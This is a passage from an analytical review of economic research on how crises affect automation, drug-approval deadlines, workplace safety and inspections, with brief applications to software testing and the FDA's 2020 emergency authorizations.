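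They then made two estimates of what firms would have done without a pandemic. One assumes that investment would have continued at its earlier pace. The other uses the plans firms reported in a similar 2016 survey, which 465 of the workplaces had also answered. The table shows, in percentage points, how much investment raised the average firm's frontier share.

| | What happened | Earlier pace continues | Firms follow their 2016 plans |
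|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic (about 3.5 years) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| During the pandemic (about 2.1 years) | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Shortfall | – | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Before the pandemic, investment added about 0.9 points a year, so a shortfall of 1.3 points equals 1.4 years of normal investment. Investment added about as much new technology in two years of the pandemic as it had in eight or nine months before.

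The 2016 plans are a valuable check because managers made them before COVID-19. But plans can be too optimistic, and neither estimate accounts for other factors that might have slowed investment after early 2020. Arntz and colleagues also could not use less-affected firms as a comparison group, because they found no reliable link between a firm's investment and its exposure to the pandemic, whether measured by local infections, forced closures or lost sales. They took this as a sign that general uncertainty and weak demand had held back firms everywhere. That is plausible, but it means the case for a slowdown depends on comparing one period with another.

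Managers' answers about their equipment were also inconsistent. In 2022, managers at firms that had answered both surveys recalled that the frontier share had risen by 2.4 points since 2016. But the share they reported in 2022 was, on average, 2.4 points lower than the share their firms had reported in 2016. Perhaps their standard for calling a technology advanced had risen. On either measure, investments made before the pandemic were associated with much larger increases than those made during it, so the evidence for a slowdown is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 1.4 years.

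When interviewed, firms weren't planning to make up the lost ground, although they may have done so later. On average, they expected to raise their frontier share by 5.7 percentage points over the next five years, about as much as firms had planned in 2016.

### Why another German survey found a push

Gathmann, Kagerl and colleagues (2023) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Pandemic Push*, after surveying 1,941 private German workplaces in February 2021. Almost two-thirds had invested in digital technology during the first year of the pandemic, and about half had done so because of the pandemic. In the survey, 29% of firms said the pandemic had sped up their adoption of digital technology, and only 2% said it had slowed it.

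The two surveys counted different kinds of investment. Gathmann and colleagues asked about eight kinds of digital investment, from laptops and video-meeting software to cyber-security and IT staff, but not about robots or other production machinery. The most common purchase was hardware such as laptops and cameras, which 59% of firms had bought. A firm that bought only webcams would count as an investor in this survey, but not in the one by Arntz and colleagues, who found that only 10% of firms had made a frontier investment in office technology because of the pandemic.

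Gathmann and colleagues also had no ordinary year to compare with, so it is impossible to tell how unusual two-thirds is. Managers did have to make that comparison themselves when they answered the question about speed, but a manager will easily remember the laptops that the firm bought in a hurry and may forget a project that nobody started. Many more firms invested because of the pandemic than reported that it had sped up their adoption of digital technology.

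Both surveys could be right about what they measured. German firms probably bought basic digital equipment sooner than they otherwise would have and put off larger projects, as Norwegian firms reported doing.

In *Creative Disruption*, Barth, Bryson and Dale-Olsen (2022) used a November 2020 survey of nearly 7,000 Norwegian firms with more than ten employees. Firms reported separately whether they had adopted technology because of the pandemic, excluding video-meeting programs such as Zoom and Teams, and whether they had postponed any because of it. Of these firms, 41% had adopted technology, 38% had postponed it, and 21% had done both. Asking only about adoption or only about postponement would therefore have suggested that the pandemic pushed technology investment in a single direction.

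Adopting something new is also different from automating sooner. Only 29% of the Norwegian adopters said they had brought forward a permanent change they were already planning. That is about 12% of all firms, so roughly three firms postponed a plan for every one that brought one forward. The survey counted firms and did not measure spending, so the postponed projects could have been larger or smaller than those brought forward. More productive firms were more likely to adopt and less productive ones to postpone, so the pandemic may have widened the technological gap between them.

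The reasons firms gave for postponing suggest that these results may not apply to other crises. Among firms that postponed, 55% blamed uncertainty, as the theory of the option value of waiting predicts. But 63% said that the pandemic had made changes harder to carry out, and 55% had trouble getting deliveries. An ordinary recession of similar depth wouldn't keep engineers at home or delay shipments of parts, so investment might fall less.

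Spending on AI held up better than investment in general. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, cites a McKinsey survey in which 27% of respondents said their companies had increased investment in AI because of the pandemic. Half reported no effect, and fewer than a quarter reported a cut. Private investment in AI companies rose by 9.3% in 2020, after rising by 5.7% in 2019, though the money went to fewer start-ups. But American job advertisements for AI work fell by 8.2%. Far fewer firms used AI then, two years before the release of ChatGPT, so these figures are a weak guide to what companies would do in a crisis now.

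The best evidence suggests that automation slowed. This evidence is strongest for advanced technology in Germany up to 2022 and weaker for conventional industrial robots, because neither German survey asked firms when they had bought their robots.

### Remote work instead of robots

The change in what firms bought is easier to establish than the change in how much they bought. Arntz and colleagues categorized the 2,526 office technologies that managers had named. Before the pandemic, equipment for remote work and online collaboration made up little more than a tenth of investments. Its share rose to over a fifth of investments made during the pandemic for other reasons, and to more than half of those made because of it. Arntz and colleagues found the same shift when they looked only at firms that had invested because of the pandemic, so differences between the firms investing at different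 times don't fully explain it.

Cloud computing and online sales each made up a slightly smaller share of the investments that firms attributed to the pandemic than of earlier ones, though both might have seemed useful in a lockdown. Almost none of the pandemic investments were in data analysis or in software for management, planning and product design, which had together made up over 15% of earlier investments.

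Most equipment for remote work isn't automation, since a bookkeeper who works from home still does the bookkeeping. Norwegian firms made similar choices. Among those that adopted something because of the pandemic, 85% chose new digital tools, 5% chose automation and 1% chose robots. Fewer than 3% of all the firms surveyed, including those that adopted nothing, named automation or robots. The true figure may be higher, since each firm could give only one answer and some digital tools, such as online order forms, replace clerical work. Still, the reported share is far below what business leaders were predicting. In a 2020 World Economic Forum survey cited by Saadi Sedik and Yoo, half of the large companies expected to speed up the automation of jobs.

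The option value of waiting helps explain the choice, because a firm can cancel remote access when the emergency ends but can't easily resell a robot. A third of the Norwegian adopters described their new technology as temporary.

### What happened to jobs

During the pandemic, German firms could use short-time work, a scheme in which the state pays part of employees' wages when their employer cuts their hours. Gathmann and colleagues found that firms that had invested in digital technology used the scheme less than other firms did. They also kept more of their marginal workers, people in small part-time jobs that the scheme didn't cover. The technology seems to have protected jobs in the short run.

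Firms whose work could easily move online may have been more likely to invest, and also more likely to keep their staff busy even without investing. Gathmann and colleagues addressed this by following the same firms from 2018 to 2020, and found that employment at investing and non-investing firms had moved in parallel before the pandemic. Arntz and colleagues had weaker evidence. At firms that invested because of the pandemic, the share of employees in short-time work in 2021 was about 7 percentage points lower than at firms that didn't invest. But once they accounted for how hard the pandemic had hit each firm, the gap shrank to 5 points and could have been due to chance.

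By contrast, firms that invested during the pandemic for other reasons had a share of employees in short-time work 11 to 17 percentage points higher than firms that didn't invest. Arntz and colleagues suggest that some of these firms used a quiet period to install new technology while the state supported their staff. This is the retooling argument from the theory of recessions, and it may well describe these firms. But fewer than one in ten firms belonged to this group, too few to offset the general fall in investment.

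The best evidence that infection risk led employers to replace people with machines comes from Austria. In *Infection Risk at Work, Automatability, and Employment*, Abeliansky, Prettner and Stöllinger built a model in which firms choose between robots and workers who can infect one another, then tested it on employment data from 2015 to 2021. As the model predicts, higher infection risk reduced employment in occupations that machines could take over, but not in others. Fear of infection alone should have reduced employment in both.

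Lockdowns could also explain why infection risk in Austria was linked to job losses only in automatable occupations. Ding and Saenz Molina point out that in the United States, many of the close-contact jobs that are hard to automate belong to doctors, nurses and teachers, who were essential or had secure posts. Waiters and shop assistants, whose jobs are easier to automate, also work close to other people, but their employers had to shut or lost customers. If Austria was similar, the same pattern would have appeared even if employers had not automated any jobs.

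The American evidence is also ambiguous. Chernoff and Warman found that women in the occupations they classed as high-risk had a larger initial fall in employment and a weaker recovery. Employers might have automated some of those jobs, but months of low activity in shops and offices could also explain the weaker recovery. Ding and Saenz Molina's data end in August 2020, far too early to distinguish permanent job losses from a slow recovery.

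The studies that recorded what firms bought therefore show no sign that machines replaced large numbers of workers during the pandemic. Job losses could still come later. Norwegian firms that had adopted new technology were more likely to expect their skilled workforce to grow than their unskilled one, which suggests that the effects could take years to appear.

Short-time work may also have given German firms less reason to replace workers with machines. Up to six million employees were on the scheme in the spring of 2020, working about half their usual hours. Their employers had too little work for the staff they already had, and could call them back as soon as orders returned. Chinese factories whose migrant workers could not travel had a much stronger reason to buy robots.

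## Chinese factories when migrant workers could not travel

China's zero-COVID policy restricted movement to end every outbreak, which kept many workers away from factories that still had customers. The authorities closed off Hubei province for 76 days in early 2020 and Shanghai for about 61 days in spring 2022. Between lockdowns, people needed a green code on their phones to enter workplaces or use public transport, and a yellow or red code meant one or two weeks of quarantine. A single positive test could also shut a workshop without warning.

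Chinese factories were vulnerable to travel restrictions because many of their workers are rural migrants, who made up about 39% of China's workforce in 2021. Foreign orders held up, with exports rising by about 30% in 2021, from $2.73 trillion to $3.55 trillion. Jiang and Li, in *COVID-19, Migrants, and Automation in China*, therefore treat the restrictions as a labour-supply shock. They cite a survey of 348 firms in early 2020. Firms in regions with more migrants had more absent staff and were less likely to have reopened and more likely to have raised wages, but they reported no more trouble with supplies or deliveries than other firms.

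It is unclear how many workers were missing. Jiang and Li put the fall in migrant labour at nearly 60%, but the household survey they used shows a fall of 54%. The share of people who had worked away from their hometown in the previous year dropped from 26.7% in 2018 to 12.2% in 2020, and was still 13.8% in 2022. Official statistics show a loss of 5.2 million migrants in 2020, less than 2% of the total. The official count requires six months of work away from home and the survey doesn't, but late arrivals can't explain the gap because a migrant who reached the city two months late would appear in both.

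### More robotics patents, but not more patents

Jiang and Li used a 2015 population survey to measure how much each of 2,165 counties depended on migrants. They searched patent applications from 2015 to 2024 for words such as "robot" and "manipulator" (a robotic arm). They used difference-in-differences to test whether, after the pandemic began, robotics patenting rose more in counties that had depended more on migrants. They compared counties within the same province and allowed for differences in initial wealth.

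The table shows the change associated with one standard deviation more dependence on migrants.

| Outcome | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics patents as a share of all patents | 0.79% | +0.077 points |
| Robotics patents per county per year | 10.2 | +6.7 |
| All patents | – | −0.5%, not significant |
| Robotics share where employment was high | – | +0.127 points |
| Robotics share where employment was low | – | +0.018 points, not significant |

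The first result amounts to about eight extra robotics patents for every 10,000 patents of all kinds, or a tenth more than average. The second looks much larger but is less reliable. Counties with many migrants already filed more robotics patents, so if robotics patenting had doubled everywhere, they would have gained more patents than other counties even without a labour shortage. Using logarithms to measure percentage growth should solve this problem, but Jiang and Li first added one to every count because some counties had no robotics patents, and this understates growth where counts are low.

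The share avoids that problem, but a simple comparison of averages doesn't show the effect. After the pandemic began, the share rose by 0.06 points in the more migrant-dependent half of counties and by 0.07 points in the other half. The estimate must therefore depend largely on differences within each half, and a few extremely dependent counties could strongly influence it. The estimate held up when Jiang and Li left out provincial capitals and other major cities.

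The timing fits a response to missing workers. Before 2020, the robotics share followed similar paths in counties with many migrants and counties with few. A small gap opened in 2021, widened in 2022 and then persisted. If engineers had simply used the lockdowns to file old ideas, the gap should have peaked early and then faded.

The effect was also concentrated in counties where local replacements were scarce, as the table shows. A factory in a county with many unemployed people could hire them instead of developing a machine. The difference between counties is only just statistically significant, and it is slightly weaker when counties are divided by unemployment instead of employment.

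### Infection, exports and industrial policy

Jiang and Li found no clear sign that robotics patenting rose more in densely populated counties or in those with more jobs that people can't do from home, as would be expected if firms wanted robots to keep workers apart. Accounting for both factors barely changed their main estimate.

Jiang and Li also tested whether the export boom could explain the result. Robotics patenting didn't rise more in counties that had exported more in 2014. However, a county's exports in 2014 are a poor predictor of whether it gained orders in 2021, and they accept that they can't rule out a separate effect of export demand.

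To test whether industrial policy explained their result, Jiang and Li counted terms such as "industrial robots" and "unmanned factories" in the reports of county governments. These terms became no more common in migrant-dependent counties than elsewhere. Comparing counties within a province also removes the effect of any programme that helped all of them equally. But a national robot subsidy would mostly benefit counties with many factories, which also tend to have many migrants, and county reports might never mention it. The estimate fell only slightly when Jiang and Li allowed for the size of each county's non-farm economy. That makes policy a less likely explanation, though this measure includes shops and offices as well as factories.

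Industrial policy is harder to rule out as an explanation for the national robot boom. Annual installations of industrial robots in China nearly doubled between 2019 and 2022, while installations in the rest of the world stagnated. Jiang and Li argue that a worldwide change in demand would have produced similar booms elsewhere, but demand shifted towards China, whose share of world exports rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15% in early 2021. Electronics was among the industries that gained most from this shift. Jiang and Li also list it among the migrant-dependent industries where robot use surged, so either rising demand or travel restrictions on migrant workers could explain the surge there. Earlier research linked Chinese firms' use of robots to rising wages and an ageing workforce, both of which would have continued without COVID-19.

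The statistical comparison between China and other countries is inconclusive. Taken literally, its main estimate implies that robot installations in a typical Chinese industry rose about nineteenfold relative to those elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with a national total that less than doubled, and the estimate probably reflects industries that started with almost no recorded robots. The county comparison is better evidence that missing workers mattered, but it measures patents, not installations.

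### Inventing a robot and using one

A patent records an invention that the inventor may never use. Jiang and Li reproduce two patents as examples, one held by an automation company and the other by a university. A robot maker in one county may also sell to factories in another. A rise in local patents therefore suggests that inventors expected demand for robots, but it doesn't show that nearby factories used them to replace missing workers.

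Company accounts give more direct evidence of what factories did. Among listed companies, a one standard deviation greater dependence on migrant workers was associated with 11,730 yuan more in fixed assets per employee after 2020. This result is only marginally significant, and fixed assets per employee would also rise if a company lost staff without buying new assets.

Jiang and Li also found that people who had been migrant workers before the pandemic lost about 8% to 9% of their income relative to others. They suggest that automation contributed, because the losses continued into 2022, when by their account the restrictions had ended. But Shanghai was locked down in 2022, so restrictions may still have been reducing these workers' incomes.

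*Economic Downturns, Skill Upgrading, and Export-Led Resilience* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines what employers wanted from new staff. The researchers collected job advertisements from China's three largest recruitment sites and matched 122 million of them to registered firms. They used phone-location data on how many people left home to measure how badly each city suffered between 2020 and 2022. They then scored the advertised occupations by the tasks involved.

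Where movement fell by one standard deviation more, firms posted 5.7% fewer job advertisements. They also asked for about one more month of education and one more week of experience. The advertised jobs involved slightly more analysis and more dealing with people. These task changes were statistically significant in services but not in manufacturing, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that technology changed very little in manufacturing.

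That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The estimated increase in analytical work was 0.009 standard deviations in services and 0.005 in manufacturing, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Manufacturers also raised their education and experience requirements slightly more than service firms did. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on machinery. The recruitment sites carry a disproportionate number of professional jobs, so a factory that replaced assembly workers with robots might never have advertised for them there.

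Their method also detects quick reactions better than slow ones. It relies heavily on comparing months of tight restrictions with months of looser ones, but a factory may need a year or more to choose, order and install a robot. Most of the rise in robotics patents also came late, from 2022 onward. Both studies can therefore be right, because manufacturers could have kept advertising for much the same work while inventors developed machines to do it.

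The advertisements raise doubts about whether the restrictions affected only the supply of workers. Manufacturers in harder-hit cities posted 5.3% fewer advertisements, but they should have posted more if they had lost staff and kept all their customers. Some may have stopped hiring because a lockdown had closed their plants, and others because their Chinese customers had stopped buying. Cheng and colleagues found that export growth softened the fall in vacancies, so demand mattered. Where exports grew strongly, the shift towards analytical work was smaller and employers wanted more manual labour. Factories with orders to fill seem to have looked for more workers, at least at first.

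### When American farms lost their Mexican workers

An older case gives clearer evidence on whether employers adopt machines when they lose workers. The bracero programme brought Mexican workers to the United States for seasonal farm jobs, nearly half a million a year at its peak. The US government ended the programme on December 31, 1964, hoping to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers.

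Jiang and Li cite the end of the bracero programme as a case in which a sudden loss of workers "did not trigger technology adoption". But the study they cite, *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017), found nearly the opposite. Californian tomato growers rapidly adopted mechanical harvesters as soon as the programme ended. The machines had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest, but few growers had bought them while they could still hire braceros. Tomato growers in Ohio, who were unaffected by the change, did not switch. The study also found signs that the loss of braceros encouraged mechanisation in cotton and sugar beet.

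Jiang and Li may have been thinking of a result about wages. Clemens and colleagues compared states by how much they had relied on braceros, and found that farm wages and the employment of American farm workers rose no faster in the states that lost the most braceros. Growers had adjusted in other ways, since they could buy a machine where one existed and often grew less where none did. In the states that had relied on braceros, production of tomatoes and cotton dipped only briefly. But of six major crops without a comparable machine, including lettuce and strawberries, five had large and lasting declines.

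Votes in Congress are evidence against the idea that growers allowed the programme to end because they already planned to mechanise. Representatives of the states that relied most on braceros continued to support the programme, while representatives of states that didn't need it withdrew their support.

Inventors also responded. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, counted patents for harvesting technology related to 16 crops. Foreign workers' share of seasonal labour in 1964 ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce. After the bracero programme ended, patenting rose sharply for the crops that had relied more on foreign workers, relative to the others, and stayed higher for more than 15 years. This is the closest parallel to the Chinese patent result. It also shows why patents are a poor measure of adoption, since lettuce growers lost the largest share of their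 workers but had no harvester to buy in 1965. San also found that farm values fell in the counties that had depended most on braceros, so the new technology didn't make up for the lost labour.

The Chinese and bracero cases both suggest that a crisis that removes workers encourages automation more than one that removes customers. German firms, which mainly lost customers, cut their investment in advanced technology. But the Chinese evidence is mostly about inventions, so it can't show that Chinese factories automated faster than they would have without the restrictions. The bracero case does show adoption, but American growers knew the programme had ended for good. A Chinese factory owner in 2021 couldn't know whether more lockdowns would follow, though in Leduc and Liu's model that uncertainty was a reason to automate.

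## What deadlines, lack of money and fewer inspections do to safety

Crises provide poor evidence on whether pressure weakens safety checks. COVID-19 changed what people needed, how many staff were at work and which rules applied within a few weeks, so it is hard to tell which change caused a later failure. The evidence from ordinary years is better because researchers could study one pressure at a time.

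### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Before 1993 the FDA could take as long as it liked. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees that helped fund its reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to review priority drugs within six months and others within 12. After 1997 the 12-month limit fell to 10 months. The FDA had to meet these deadlines for nine in ten applications or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once it had missed a deadline, it had much less reason to hurry, because that drug could no longer count towards the target.

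*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) uses 1,034 drugs approved since 1950 to estimate how likely the FDA was to approve a waiting drug in each month of its review. Under a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and 12 times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the FDA had this deadline. For drugs without priority, the likelihood peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 when the deadline changed to 10 months. The change in deadline is the most plausible explanation for that shift.

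But a decision made at the deadline isn't necessarily worse, since a reviewer may finish in month eight and hold the file until month ten. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) therefore looked at what happened to drugs after approval. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to receive a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label (odds ratio 4.4, 95% interval 1.2 to 20.5).

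An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. Suppose that 5 in every 100 drugs approved at other times later receive a black-box warning (an invented figure), so the odds are 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.4 gives about 19 in every 100 for drugs approved just before the deadline. The bottom of the interval gives 6 in 100 and the top gives 52, so the data are compatible with almost no difference or a very large one. Intervals this wide are common when the event is rare, because a few drugs can change the result substantially.

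Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, disputed the finding in the same journal that year, and Nardinelli and Lanthier challenged it again with other colleagues in 2017. The main question was whether the result was robust, which was fair because the estimate was so imprecise. The fullest answer is Carpenter's 2012 study with new colleagues, which covered a longer period and followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. The intervals below are calculated from that study's standard errors.

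| Later event | Odds ratio for approvals just before a deadline | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Some dosage forms discontinued | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved just before a deadline also had about 70% more safety alerts. The link between these approvals and serious problems is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

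More data can't settle whether the rush caused the problems, because the FDA chose when to approve each drug. Reviewers may approve the clearest cases early and leave the doubtful ones until the deadline. Those doubtful drugs would cause more problems even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs with similar characteristics, and also compared last-minute approvals with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before 1993. The results held up both times. The comparison with earlier drugs is useful because their reviewers had no deadline, but medicine and the monitoring of side effects had also changed since then.

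If the deadline did cause harm, it may have done so by cutting short the last steps of the review, when reviewers settle a drug's label, including its doses and warnings. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that they were rushing to finish labels and had too little time to consult outside experts. Carpenter and colleagues found that expert committees reviewed a smaller share of drugs after the deadline was introduced. The evidence that they reviewed fewer of the last-minute approvals is weaker, because only one of two estimates was statistically significant.

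The review deadlines may still have done more good than harm, as Carpenter and colleagues accept. Patients got useful drugs sooner, and the fees paid for more reviewers.

### Rushing to finish before the holidays

Officials also hurry when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in other countries, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Cohen and colleagues knew of no agency with a December quota, and the FDA's budget year ends in September. They concluded that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

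Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The estimate is clearly statistically significant for Europe but narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for America. The gap was larger in years when agencies left more of their approvals until December.

A rushed review is the most likely explanation, although researchers can't observe how carefully anyone read a file. Agencies don't seem to have left their hardest cases until the end of the year, since December drugs were no more novel than others, and the American result held after Cohen and colleagues allowed for priority status and market size. Companies also don't appear to have timed their weakest applications for when reviewers were busy, because the drugs that caused more problems were those actually approved in December, not those whose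 normal review period ended then.

Cohen and colleagues also estimated that these rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but this figure deserves little weight. It counts extra reported deaths as deaths caused by the drugs, although a report shows only that someone suspected a drug. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug earlier.

One of their proposed remedies is for an agency to put year-end approvals in a "holding tank" and review them again in early January, before the drugs go on sale. This could also work in emergencies, with the second review after release because people need the product at once.

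### When firms run short of money

Companies rarely record how much they spend on safety, so researchers study injuries instead. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to their parent companies' accounts. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate.

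Something else, such as bad management, could cause both debt and injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash some firms had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 the US government let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2008 banks stopped lending, which hurt firms whose loans happened to fall due that year. Changes in the oil price altered the cash available to oil producers that also owned other businesses, such as factories. For each event, they compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

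| Event | Estimated change in injury rate | Change implied by one standard deviation of cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, more cash | about −2.4% | −8.7% |
| Credit crisis, less cash | about +2.8% | +11.9% |
| Oil price doubles, more cash | about −2.2% | −8.4% |

The percentages in the middle column are calculated from Cohn and Wardlaw's estimates. The right-hand column gives the figures they emphasise, but these are large extrapolations. For the tax holiday and the credit crisis, one standard deviation is more than three times the change in cash they estimated for the affected firms.

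The results from all three events point in the same direction, and different firms were exposed to each, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain them all. The 2008 test is the closest to a real crisis but also the weakest. Firms with large debts due that year differed from the others in size and industry, and their injury rates had followed a different trend before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw repeated the test with firms matched on one characteristic at a time. The estimate always had the expected sign and was statistically significant in all but one case, which is reassuring but doesn't remove the problem. The oil test is limited because it included only 19 oil producers.

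Safety spending is easy to cut when cash is short. Its benefits arrive slowly, and because serious accidents are rare, a manager can't easily show which ones the money prevented. Pressure from lenders also seems to reduce safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened when firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors intervened to cut costs.

The risk can also fall on customers. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At early-1980s accident rates, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The basic estimate is only marginally significant, but the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline's more and less profitable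 years, so the pattern can't be entirely due to well-managed airlines being both more profitable and safer.

The link was strongest among smaller airlines, and there was no clear link among the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow, or that the aviation regulator may watch them more closely.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, so safety did not simply improve with profit. For every 10% by which results missed or exceeded the airline's profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Perhaps managers are most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would let them reach the goal. If so, a firm just short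 of its profit target may be more dangerous than one far short of it, and the target may affect safety in much the same way as a deadline.

### Why recorded injuries fall in recessions

Recorded workplace injuries fall in recessions, the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of money made work more dangerous. In *Cyclical Fluctuations in Workplace Accidents*, Boone and van Ours found lower accident rates in rich countries when unemployment was high or rising.

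This could be because people work shorter hours at an easier pace, which makes them less likely to get hurt. Another explanation, from Boone and van Ours, is that workers hide injuries when they fear losing their jobs. Fatal accidents, which are almost impossible to hide, didn't vary with the business cycle. *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) supports this explanation with Austrian records. Workers who reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later, and workers reported fewer moderate accidents when dismissals at their firm seemed likely.

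Under-reporting is only part of the explanation, though. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied American metal mines from 1983 to 2015. World markets set metal prices, so a rise in the copper price gives a copper mine a reason to produce more, whatever its safety record. After a 10% price rise, hours worked rose by about 3% and injuries per full-time worker by about 1.5%. Current injuries were unrelated to future prices, as we would expect if price rises caused the increase in injuries.

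Severe injuries and injuries with an obvious cause at work, which are harder to conceal, also became more common when prices were high. The increase therefore probably wasn't due only to workers feeling freer to report injuries when their jobs were safe. Government inspectors, who don't depend on workers' reports, found about 1.3% more safety violations on routine visits after a 10% price rise. Inexperienced recruits explained only part of the increase in injuries, because injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months.

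When the price of silver rises, a company that owns a silver mine and a gold mine has more money to spend on both, but no new reason to hurry work at the gold mine. Charles and colleagues found that injuries fell at mines in the gold mine's position, which fits the research on cash: more cash made mines safer. A higher price for a mine's own metal still made it more dangerous overall, because stopping work for training or repairs then cost more.

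When sales fall in a recession, stopping work for safety costs a company less, but the company also has less money to spend on safety. In mining, the slower pace of work appears to matter more than the lack of money, so the fall in recorded injuries is probably partly real and partly a result of under-reporting. The proportions are unknown, and they may differ in other industries.

A crisis that raises demand is more worrying. A firm that makes ventilators in a pandemic or ammunition in a war may have plenty of money and still neglect safety, because every hour spent on training or maintenance reduces its output. Subsidies would help such a firm pay for safety equipment but wouldn't remove its reason to hurry.

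### What happens when inspectors stay away

Inspectors usually visit workplaces where they expect trouble, so comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections look useless or even harmful. California avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared these workplaces with similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

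American inspectors made far fewer visits in 2020. The federal workplace safety agency received 15% more complaints between February and October than in the same period of 2019 but carried out 50% fewer inspections, according to a 2021 audit by the Labor Department's inspector general. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that the FDA had postponed almost all its inspections of foreign drug plants from March 2020.

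We can't work out from the Californian result how many injuries these cuts caused. Inspectors visit only a small share of workplaces in any year, so even a large effect at each one would add little to the national total. The damage would be greater if other employers took less care because they no longer expected a visit. Some visits may have been worth postponing, since many workplaces had closed or had fewer people in them, and an inspector could have carried the virus between sites. But there was more reason than usual to inspect a meat plant that stayed open and crowded.

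In March 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would generally not penalise companies that missed routine monitoring and reporting because of COVID-19. *The Effects of Increased Pollution on COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (Persico and Johnson, 2021) found that air pollution then rose by about 12% in counties with many industrial polluters, relative to counties with few. Companies may have polluted more because they expected less scrutiny. But lockdowns cut traffic more in some places than in others, and many factories kept running, so the gap could have widened even under normal enforcement.

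### From drugs and factories to software

The evidence that inspections prevent injuries is the strongest, because workplaces were selected for inspection at random. However, the experiment tested the effect of inspectors visiting, not of their stopping visits for a year. The evidence from metal prices is nearly as convincing, and it shows that pressure to produce can harm safety even when a firm has money. The evidence on cash shortages is good but less precise. Deadlines clearly change when officials make decisions, but how much harm they do is less certain.

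Software differs from drugs and mines in ways that affect how well all these results apply to it. Developers usually choose their own release dates, so they can postpone a launch more easily than the FDA can miss a legal deadline. But the December approvals suggest that people also rush to meet dates that nobody has imposed. If developers do the same, the checks most at risk are those left until last, such as a final round of testing or an outside review.

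Developers can also withdraw a faulty update to an online service within hours, whereas a doctor can't take back a swallowed dose. A shorter test may therefore be reasonable for software whose faults are easy to notice and reverse, especially if it is released in stages. It is harder to justify for software that could leak medical records or help someone break into a power station, because a later update can't undo the harm.

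Lack of money may affect safety more in software. American mines must report their injuries every quarter, but many software failures have no comparable public record. That makes it even harder for a safety team to show what its work has prevented, and easier for a manager to cut its budget. The percentages from factories and airlines can't be applied to software, because a testing budget and an injury rate measure different things.

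Rose suggests that close regulation may have protected safety at the largest airlines. If so, the same financial pressure could harm safety more at a software company that no regulator inspects.

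## Antibody tests and vaccines at the US drug regulator in 2020

In 2020 the FDA treated antibody tests and vaccines very differently during the same emergency. On March 16 it let companies sell antibody tests, which check blood for signs of past infection, without FDA review beforehand. On October 6 it told vaccine makers to follow trial volunteers for about two months before asking for authorization, although the president wanted a vaccine before the November election.

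### What emergency use authorization requires

The FDA normally approves a medical test only when it has reasonable assurance that the test is safe and effective. Emergency use authorization, which has existed since 2004, has looser requirements. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's internal watchdog, sets out four conditions:

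- the disease is serious or life-threatening;
- it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective;
- it is reasonable to believe that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved alternative is available.

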